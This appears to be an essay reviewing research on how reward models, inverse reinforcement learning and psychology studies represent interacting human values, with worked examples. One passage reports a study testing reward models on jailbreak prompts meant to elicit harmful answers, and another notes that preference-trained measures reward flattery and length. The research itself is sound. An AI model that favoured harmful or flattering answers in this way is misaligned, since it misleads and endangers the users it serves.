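Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies measure importance at all. Nearly everyone would pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. They add that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe, and the network has to estimate one from similar pairs.

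Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and the labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Training on prices should help to predict prices, but the gain shows that the amounts weren't mere noise. The labellers only stated what they would pay, without actually paying it. Even so, researchers could use such questions to reveal an interaction quite directly, by asking the woman what she would pay for freedom in a safe home and in an unsafe one.

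For many purposes, the order of the scores is enough. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so it can use any transformation of the true scores that keeps their order. This seems right for picking the best of several answers. But the additive scores rank the answers correctly and still misdescribe how the woman's values combine.

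### How pooling hides an interaction

Developers usually train a reward model on the choices of many people, and its input doesn't identify who made each one. Suppose half of a group value the four arrangements at 0, 4, 3 and 10, as the old woman does. The other half value them at 0, 4, 3 and 4, so freedom adds nothing for them once they are safe. The interaction is 3 in the first half and 4 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −3 in the second. The average scores are 0, 4, 3 and 7, which are additive even though nobody in the group has additive values.

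However, Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices does not produce these averages. People in the first half choose having both over having safety alone 99.8% of the time, and people in the second half, who are indifferent, do so 50% of the time. The pooled rate is 74.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 for having both, although the average lead is 3. The network's best fit to all six pairs gives scores of about 0, 3.9, 3.0 and 4.9. These imply an interaction of about −2, as if safety and freedom each made the other less valuable. The distortion arises because choice rates can't exceed 100%, so the first half's strong preference for both moves the pooled rate hardly more than a moderate preference would.

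Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Examples include a rater's mood, the instruction the rater was following and, when developers pool the data, the rater's identity. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a network that can assign any scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that sparse data and limited models obscure this ranking rule in practice, and that Borda counts favour compromise answers over polarizing ones.

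Ranking by Borda count can go badly wrong when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But four out of five users choose the answer without the grants, so training ranks that answer higher.

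Hidden context does little harm when its effect on each option is random, has the same spread for every option, and is independent between options. The learned ranking then usually matches the ranking by average value. The care example does not meet these conditions, because the two halves agree about three arrangements and disagree only about having both. Interactions that differ from person to person will tend to fail in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only such anonymous comparisons can recover the ranking by average value in every case.

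They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then ran the resulting reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

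As an alternative, the researchers trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. These models explained much less of the variation in scores when trained on the combined data, as one would expect if the data mixed two standards. Used in the ordinary way, they favoured harmful answers slightly more often than the standard model did. When the researchers instead ranked answers by the low end of each range, the better of two versions favoured harmful answers only 13.4% of the time and judged helpfulness almost as well as before. In the care example, a method like this should ideally give a wide range for having both and narrow ranges for the other arrangements, so that researchers could see where people disagreed, though not why.

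Anonymous comparisons may not measure such a range accurately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method in a broad class that fits models by minimizing an average loss can reliably estimate how much the difference between two options' scores varies from person to person. Siththaranjan and colleagues get their ranges by assuming that the scores of any two options vary independently, so the ranges are better treated as a warning sign than as a measurement.

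Asking each person to make the same comparison more than once can reveal a disagreement that single answers conceal. If everyone in the care example compared "both" with "safety only" twice, 62% would choose "both" each time. In a group of identical people with the same overall rate of 74.9%, only 56% would. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how many repeats it takes to rank options by their average value, building on a result from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that one comparison per person can be too few however many people take part. They found that the necessary and sufficient number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average values. A simpler method, averaging each person's estimated scores, can need a number proportional to 1/Δ². These results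 assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise. One large public dataset of chatbot comparisons had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and few of those would have been repeats.

Developers can also record who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a small set of scoring functions shared by everyone and a set of weights for each person, so a few comparisons are enough to fit a new person's weights. The care example would need only two shared functions. One scores the four arrangements 0, 4, 3 and 7, and the other scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. The scores for people in the first half are the first function plus three times the second, and the scores for the other half are the first minus three times the second, which recovers both interactions, 3 and −3.

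### Values, beliefs and mistakes

Even perfect data on a single person would not solve the problem of Ben and the anchovies, because behaviour shows only the combined result of what people want, what they believe and how well they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes their biases and errors. An observer who knows exactly what the person will do in every situation still can't work out the reward function from this behaviour. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions.

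Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such explanations, if the simplest is the one that the shortest computer program can produce. They describe three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation of the behaviour could be, because each takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and always succeeds. In the third, she wants to avoid everything she does and always fails. A sensible account of her values would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases in detail. One such bias is that an irrelevant number shown beforehand sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument that the sensible account is longer is informal,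 and they call it a conjecture. They make a stronger case that any sensible account has a mirror image of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite of what we think and plans in reverse.

So the old woman may like safety and freedom and usually choose well, or dislike both and usually choose badly. Her behaviour fits both accounts, though nobody would take the second seriously. To rule it out, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these, since we often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake.

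Reward models already include one such assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the option they value more at least half the time, which rules out the possibility that they usually choose what they value less. This assumption helps much less with systematic mistakes. If raters tend to prefer long answers because they mistake length for care, the model will give long answers high scores. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based measures rewarded length, polish or flattery, sometimes without penalizing factual errors.

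False or unknown beliefs cause a similar problem. A reward model could treat a care home that offers freedom as one option and score its worth to the woman correctly, but the score would not show how much of that worth came from her belief about walking and how much from an interaction between her values.

Inverse reinforcement learning can leave the same gap, which Skalse and colleagues describe exactly. Behaviour may fix the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes but not the reward of each outcome. Suppose the woman's values are those in her table and she thinks the care home gives her a 60% chance of being safe. The home is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. A learned reward function might give 7.2 to each outcome, or 12 to having both and 0 to freedom alone, and still average 7.2. If her chance of being safe then fell to 20%, the true value of the home would fall to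 4.4, but the two learned functions would put it at 7.2 and 2.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one setting can be wrong in almost any way in another setting where actions have different consequences. Their proof applies only if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, not just on the action.

They also point out that this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. If the learned reward is used only to choose well in the same setting, all the candidate functions may recommend the same actions. The ambiguity matters when somebody changes the setting or treats the reward function as a description of the person.

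Researchers can narrow the possibilities by observing people in settings where the same action has different consequences, or by combining kinds of data that are ambiguous in different ways. They can also ask the woman what she thinks freedom would do for her safety, but they must then assume that she answers honestly and knows what she believes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people's mistakes come from making sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which they say may avoid the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. A system that assumed this could give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer, and could often recognize a failed plan as a failure. But any such assumption can be false, and more data may then just make the system more confident in the wrong values.

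### Thick concepts and hard choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as a representation of values, even if a system knew all of a person's preferences. They call preference a thin concept because it leaves out the reasons behind it. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from thick concepts, so a system that has only the preferences will struggle to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse.

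An obvious reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, is to treat each value as a feature. A system could estimate how honest and how helpful an answer is, then combine the two estimates into a score. They object that this oversimplifies values. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. But the output of any calculation can serve as a feature, and a large network can in principle carry out complicated calculations. The reply therefore seems adequate for representing values, but it doesn't explain how the network would find the right features when the rater's label records only which answer won, not whether it won for its honesty or its helpfulness.

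Their other objection is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test, which is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equally good, the person would now prefer the improved one. If the person still has no preference, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

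A single score can't represent this pattern. Suppose someone chooses between A and B at random, picks an improved version of A over the original 95% of the time, and still chooses at random between the improved version and B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first two facts imply that the improved version should beat B 95% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores predict that the improved version beats A 79% of the time and B 66% of the time, when the actual rates are 95% and 50%. The data contain clear evidence that the choice between the improved version and B is hard, but the scores represent it as a mild preference for the improved version.

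Wang disagrees with a minority of philosophers who think there is always a fact about which option is better, even if people in hard cases don't know it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences do have gaps of this kind, though a defender of the minority view could say that these gaps also reflect ignorance.

A more practical reply is that a system has to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which defends the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values have no common measure, accepts that a system facing a hard choice must weigh values against each other, break the tie arbitrarily or hand the decision to a person. Using a score amounts to weighing them. This is a decent defence of using a score to reach decisions but a poor one of treating it as an account of what someone values, since a weighting that the system needed in order to act may not be one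 the person holds. A system could also hand over only the hard choices if it could identify them, but two equal scores don't show whether the options are equally good or incommensurable.

To keep the distinction, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. In the model, a person first judges the options by each value separately, then combines these judgements where the person is willing to, and then decides. The second stage can leave some pairs of options unranked. They offer this as a framework for research and report no tests of it.

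### Could accurate prediction produce a model of values anyway?

A network that outputs one number may still represent a great deal internally. Its training rewards only accurate prediction, but one good way to predict a person's choices across many situations is to keep track of what she wants and believes. Someone who understood why the old woman wants freedom could predict her choices about care homes, panic buttons and daily walks from the same few facts. The more varied the training data, the more representing such facts would improve a network's predictions.

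Large language models have a head start on learning from preferences, because developers first train them on huge amounts of text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these models seem to pick up the roles evaluative words play in human language, and may approximate the meaning of many of them. They add that language models were still weak at combining concepts and would make poor models of people on their own, but the findings they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024 and may no longer hold.

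Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out. It shows that neither perfect prediction nor simplicity singles out a person's real values, but a trained network is not the shortest program that fits the data. What it learns also depends on its design and its earlier training, which includes a vast amount of writing in which people explain one another's actions by what they want, believe and get wrong. That writing may well reflect the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share, in which case a language model could acquire them without anyone spelling them out.

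This is a reason for hope, but far from a guarantee. A network could learn to talk about people's reasons the way people do and still predict their choices from something else, such as how often similar people chose similar options. High accuracy on ordinary choices wouldn't show whether its predictions depended on those reasons. A better test is to change one of the facts behind a choice, such as what the woman's physiotherapist tells her about walking. A network that represents her wish for freedom as partly a means to safety should then change its prediction, while one that has learned only how often she chooses freedom would have no basis for doing so.

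## How people combine values when they judge

If moral judgements were additive, each consideration would have a fixed weight, and anyone who knew a person's weights could predict their judgement in a new case. Psychologists can test this by fitting an additive model to many judgements and studying the cases it gets wrong. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about forty million such judgements from people in more than two hundred countries. In each dilemma, the participant decided whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and hit one group or swerve and hit another. The groups were drawn from twenty types of character, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals and dogs.

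### Using a predictor to find what an additive model misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model gave each type of character a fixed value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted one penalty from a side's total if saving that side meant swerving, and another if the pedestrians on that side were crossing illegally. The difference between the two totals determined the probability of saving each side, as in the Bradley-Terry model. This model predicted 75.6% of new choices correctly, compared with 71.9% for a version using only the characters' values and 63.0% for one using only the penalties.

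They then trained a neural network on the same facts about each dilemma, without specifying how the facts combine. It did worse than the additive model on small samples but better on large ones, eventually reaching 76.8%, so the additive model was evidently missing something systematic.

Researchers usually look at a model's largest errors to find out what it is missing, but in a dataset this large many of those errors are flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so a single odd result affects it less. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the additive model with the network instead of with the raw data. They show that this works better when the network's errors are small enough compared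 with the noise in the data. Nobody can check that condition directly, so they took the network's higher accuracy as a sign that it held.

The two models' predictions differed most for dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one of these, the additive model predicted that 69.9% of participants would let the car hit the person, and the network predicted 27.2%. The actual figure was 30.1%. In the additive model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Most participants seemed to put humans before animals regardless of whether the car had to swerve or who was crossing illegally, so the researchers added a separate principle for dilemmas of this kind.

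They repeated the process four times. The first round added six contrasts between the groups: humans and animals, young and old, fit and fat, larger and smaller groups, male and female, and high and low status. The second added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people. The third added combinations of two conditions, and the fourth added combinations of three, such as a dilemma between humans and animals in which the humans are crossing illegally and the car is heading towards them.

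| Model | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fixed values and two penalties | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

This work raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. There wasn't much more to gain, because people disagree about many of these dilemmas. Even a table of the majority's answer to every dilemma would match only 80.4% of choices, and that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the table on the same data they used to build it.

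Giving the network the six contrasts as extra inputs improved its predictions on small samples but not on large ones. With enough data, the original network had apparently learned to construct the contrasts itself. This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict can pick up interactions. But the network needed a very large number of choices, and people still had to study where its predictions differed from a simpler model's to find out what it had learned.

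### Three effects tested on new participants

A search through millions of choices will turn up some patterns by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions and then ran new experiments to test three of the patterns they had found.

The most direct test of whether values add up concerned what the researchers call the age of responsibility. Participants chose between saving a child and saving an old person, or between the same two with another adult added to each side. If values add up, the extra adults cancel out and the choice should stay the same. The researchers predicted that it would change only when the child's side was crossing illegally, because an adult can be blamed for breaking the law and a child often can't. They found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they expected one, and none in seven of the eight where they didn't. Matching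 the prediction in ten of twelve comparisons is a respectable result, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

This effect is also hard to explain as a result of pooling different people's choices. The extra adults would cancel out for anyone with additive values, however differently people valued children and old people. Schwarz would probably call blame a missing attribute, but a model with only the attributes "child", "adult" and "crossing illegally" would still need an interaction.

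The second effect was that people seemed to exclude criminals from the priority they gave humans over animals. Participants in the experiment chose whether to save a dog or a man, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved the criminal 11% to 28% less often than the other men, and all 18 comparisons were significant. An additive model with a low value for criminals would also predict this, so the evidence for an interaction comes from the modelling. The model already gave criminals their own value, and it still predicted better once the researchers stopped applying the human-over-animal principle to them.

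The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal to show whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. If the car was heading for the person participants tended to value more (a woman rather than a man, or an athlete rather than a large person), the share who saved that person was about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading for the person they tended to value less, the share who saved that person was well below halfway. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they value more. All eight of their predictions succeeded.

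An additive model can produce some of this asymmetry, though, because of the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose saving the less valued person scores −1, plus 1.5 if they are crossing legally or minus 1.5 if illegally. The probabilities of saving them are then 62% for legal crossing, 8% for illegal crossing and 27% without a signal, which is below the 35% midpoint of the first two. If saving the more valued person scores 0, the same adjustments give 82%, 18% and 50%, and the last is exactly at the midpoint. The real effect may well be larger than the curve alone would produce. Participants treated the less valued person almost as though they were crossing illegally, and the researchers first noticed the effect as an error in a model that already used the curve. But comparing percentages with their midpoint doesn't show whether the asymmetry comes from the curve or from how people combine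 values.

### How people explain their choices

Choices alone rarely show people's reasons, so for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. The patients were described by six features, including the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list.

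Some participants gave each patient points, and others went by the most important feature on which the patients clearly differed. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One reasoned that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

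Thresholds like these seem to violate linearity, although Keswani and colleagues argue that they violate the additivity of linear models. A rule that gives one point for having any dependents and another for having waited over five years is still additive, because neither point depends on the other. Two participants did describe an interaction, saying that child dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough to suggest that they are. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects. Some ignored small differences, which can make their judgments impossible to represent with any single score per patient. If a one-year difference in waiting time never counts but a two-year difference does, patient A can tie with B, and B with C, although A beats C.

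The interviews also revealed instrumental reasons that a list of weights would leave out. Some participants cared about waiting time because they took it as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. A model that had learned only the weights couldn't predict which participants would care less about waiting time if a new treatment made dialysis painless.

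What people say about their decisions is imperfect evidence of how they make them. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview, and some confused the way they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Many said that weighing the features best described their approach, but none could give precise weights.

### Learning a separate rule for each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent such rules. It learns a separate function for each feature. The function may ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less weight to further increases. The model then adds the results for each patient and uses the difference between two patients' totals to choose between them. A function can also depend on the value of another feature, so the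 model can represent interactions.

The researchers derived this structure from conditions on how people compare options. Suppose someone compares one patient with a second who differs in one feature, a third who differs in another feature, and a fourth who differs in both. If the first two comparisons always determine the third, and some consistency conditions hold, then each patient's score must be a sum of separate functions, one per feature. If the first two comparisons determine the third only when certain other features are fixed, the score is still a sum for each setting of those features, but the functions can differ between settings.

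The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies of kidney allocation, and to each of five simulated decision-makers programmed with rules like those from the interviews. They compared these models with logistic regression, which here amounts to a weighted sum of the features, and with decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Average accuracy on new choices | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated |
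|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule for each feature | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the learned rules predicted hardly any better than a weighted sum. The gain was larger for the simulated decision-makers, but the model used for them allowed no interactions, so the gain came from thresholds and other non-linear rules.

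One person's results in the first study show that a more accurate model can miss the structure of someone's judgments. According to the model with learned rules, which had an accuracy of 78%, this person cared about the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents, and treated one dependent as nearly equivalent to two. The decision tree found both patterns with an accuracy of 70%, while logistic regression reached 76% but found neither.

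This person may not really think that way. The model's 2-point lead over logistic regression is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, and the paper reports no interview that could confirm the rule. For the simulated decision-makers, the researchers knew the true rules. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the model recovered that threshold even though it beat logistic regression by only 76% to 74%. This makes it plausible that the method finds real rules, but Cousins and colleagues say it still needs studies with users.

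### Compromises between conflicting values

In the car and kidney dilemmas, people must favour one side completely. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used a dilemma that allows compromises. A country is certain to win a war, and bombing its enemy's civilians would end the fighting sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, the country could spare all 4 million civilians at risk, in which case 6 million soldiers would die. It could also sacrifice all the civilians and save almost all the soldiers, or choose one of three options in between. Each of the 1,745 American participants judged 21 such scenarios twice. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed varied between scenarios. Between the two rounds, the researchers changed whether the civilians had supported the war or whether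 the soldiers had volunteered.

Most participants (71%) chose a compromise in at least one round. Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's choices could come from one consistent ranking of outcomes. Choosing an outcome over other available ones implies ranking it at least as high as them, so a person's choices can contradict each other, sometimes only through a chain of several choices. Simulated participants who answered at random contradicted themselves a median of 61 times. Among real participants, between 71% and 78% never did, depending on the version of the dilemma. Always giving the same extreme answer guarantees consistency, so the people who compromised are a better test. Between 58% and 64% of them never contradicted themselves.

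These results are evidence against the idea that moral values can't be traded off at all. Guzmán and colleagues use them to argue against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which they take to imply that people can't weigh an emotional prohibition on harm against the number of lives saved. Greene (2023) objected in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment ...* that his theory allows compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of his theory could explain why the people who compromised were so consistent. The dispute is about the mental process behind these judgments, and either side could accept that people make consistent trade-offs.

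Compromise can easily look like evidence of interaction, as though people wanted some of each value because the two are worth more together. But the function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average responses is additive. With one of its parameters rounded to 2, and with *c* million civilians spared and *s* million soldiers saved, the rightness of an outcome when neither group is willing is

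√0.61 × √*c* + √0.39 × √*s*.

Because of the square roots, each further million saved from one group adds less to the score than the million before. In the version with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the formula gives 1.56 for sparing all the civilians and 1.53 for saving all the soldiers. The highest score, 2.19, goes to sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers. Diminishing returns are enough to produce this compromise without an interaction.

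However, the choices don't rule out an interaction between civilians and soldiers. Squaring every score leaves their order unchanged but turns the formula into 0.61*c* + 0.39*s* + 0.98√(*cs*), where the last term is such an interaction.

The evidence is better for an interaction between saving lives and consent. The weight on civilians' lives was 0.61 when neither group was willing. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. How much a life counted therefore depended on whether the person had accepted the risk, and a model with one fixed weight for civilians would be wrong in at least two of these situations.

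### Why simple sums predict so well

Several of these studies found departures from simple addition, yet weighted sums predicted most of the choices. Weighted sums have also done well in other prediction research. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed research on predicting a number, such as a graduate student's average grade, from other numbers. Weighted sums outperformed experts' intuition, even when nobody had chosen the weights to fit the data, and giving every factor the same weight worked well. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as accurately as weights fitted to the original sample.

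Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells an example from Dawes in which a formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In one set of data, the result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that each argument cancels out one occasion of sex.

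Adding up factors can predict judgements well even when the true rule is purely an interaction between them, provided that each factor always pushes the judgement in the same direction. Suppose a doctor scores patients by multiplying their need by the benefit they would get, each rated from 1 to 5. There are 25 possible patients and 300 pairs, and the doctor prefers one patient in 288 of those pairs. Adding the two ratings instead picks the same patient in 264 of the 288, ties in 20 and picks the wrong one in 4. With guesses for the ties, the sum would be right about 95% of the time. But it would badly misrepresent what the doctor values, because one more point of benefit always adds 1 to the sum, whereas it adds between 1 and 5 to the doctor's score, depending on the patient's need.

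A gain as small as the 1.2 points in the Moral Machine data can also come from a large difference between models on a few dilemmas. The gain from using a better model equals the share of cases in which the two models favour different options, multiplied by the margin by which people prefer the better model's option. If two models disagreed about 3% of dilemmas, and people favoured the better model's option by 70% to 30%, the gain would be 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2 points. The worse model could contradict a clear majority in all of those dilemmas, perhaps including every case with a person crossing illegally and an animal in the other lane, and still be only 1.2 points less accurate overall.

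### What the dilemmas leave out

The car and war dilemmas specify the outcome of each choice. This makes the choices easier to analyse but leaves no role for the beliefs that create instrumental dependence. Someone who values obeying the law mainly because it keeps people safe has no reason to use that belief when the dilemma already states who will die. The kidney studies leave more room for beliefs, and the interviews suggest that people use them. For example, they may guess from a patient's age whether the patient's children are still young.

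Researchers also choose the features in advance, so they can only find interactions between features they thought to include. The Moral Machine includes characters and traffic signals but no promises, friendships or shared history. Participants face no real consequences either, and Guzmán and colleagues say that a judgement about what is right informs behaviour but doesn't determine it.

Guzmán and colleagues also suggest that people construct the weights afresh for each situation and then discard them. As evidence, they report that 78% of participants judged differently when the willingness of civilians or soldiers changed, and that most of these people made few contradictory judgments within each version. A single stable set of values that includes consent could also explain this. If Guzmán and colleagues are right, though, weights learned from one dilemma might not carry over to another,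 even for the same person.

A further limit of the main Moral Machine analysis is that Agrawal and colleagues fitted one model to everyone's answers. That model can show that the public as a whole penalizes children less for crossing illegally, but not whether the people who care most about protecting the young also care least about traffic law.

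## Whether predictors reproduce the links between people's values

A model can correctly predict how many people give each answer to every survey question and still get the correlations between people's values wrong. Suppose 100 residents in each of three towns say whether safety is very important to them and whether freedom is. In every town, 50 say yes to each question.

| | Yes to both | Yes to safety only | Yes to freedom only | No to both | Correlation |
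|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Town A** | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| **Town B** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Town C** | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1 |

The marginal distribution of a question is the spread of answers to that question alone, and it is the same in all three towns. A model that simulated residents by tossing a fair coin for each answer would match it in every town, but would reproduce how residents combine their answers only in town B. The difference matters for planning care homes, because half the residents of town A want a home that offers both safety and freedom, and nobody in town C does.

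### Links between questions in the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of simulated survey respondents compare only the marginals, which are the distributions of answers to each question taken separately. The paper tests predictions about groups of people, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers politics, religion, trust and other subjects in many countries. The ten groups are men, women, two age groups, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives.

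The researchers compared two ways of making a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, answer as each group would. The first was persona prompting, which tells the model which group to speak for. The second was OpinionGPT, an existing set of add-ons to the same model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of one group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. The researchers drew 500 answers to every question from each version.

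OpinionGPT's marginals (the distributions of answers to each question) were closer to the survey's than the unmodified model's were for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting's for eight. Persona prompting made the answers too uniform, often giving a whole group the same stereotyped answer. OpinionGPT often produced more disagreement within a group than the survey found.

To test the links, Williams and colleagues left out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order and calculated each group's average answer to the other 175. They then correlated the averages for every pair of questions across the ten groups, which gave one list of 15,225 correlations for the survey and one for each method. They scored how closely each method's list matched the survey's, where 1 would mean exactly the same pattern. They repeated this after merging the questions into 12 topics.

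| | Match with survey, questions | Match with survey, topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Survey averages shuffled at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two halves of the survey data | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The method that matched the marginals better was therefore worse at reproducing which answers go together, though both did poorly. For questions, OpinionGPT's typical error in a single correlation was slightly smaller (0.64, against 0.68), but both errors were much closer to that of the shuffled averages (0.85) than to the difference between the two halves of the survey (0.006). Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's add-ons may have diverged because they were trained separately, whereas persona prompts all use one model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

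Phi-3 Mini is tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers list their reliance on one small model as a limitation, so the scores are poor evidence about the best current systems. The use of group averages matters more for studying how values are linked. The model answered each question independently, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers could be compared across questions. Each correlation instead uses the averages of ten overlapping groups (a conservative German woman belongs to at least three). Correlations between group averages can also differ from those between individuals. People in more religious regions might also trust the army more, even if religiousness and trust in the army were unrelated within each region. The score of 0.999 shows that the survey measures the group pattern very precisely, but not that ten groups capture how values go together in individuals.

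### Simulated partisans

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared individuals in a study that predicted Americans' political opinions. They gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys and had the models answer as those people. One survey asked 622 people about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey about federal spending. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, took all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took only the one with 622 respondents.

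In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in the human samples. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among real people, and members of the same party differed too little. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged have consistent ideologies. By that account, the simulated respondents were more like politically engaged people than like most citizens.

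GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure and produced both the 4.6 and the 7.6. More capable models may exaggerate more, but some of the difference could come from the procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the researchers questioned the open models one item at a time. A model that has its earlier answers in context may keep later ones consistent with them.

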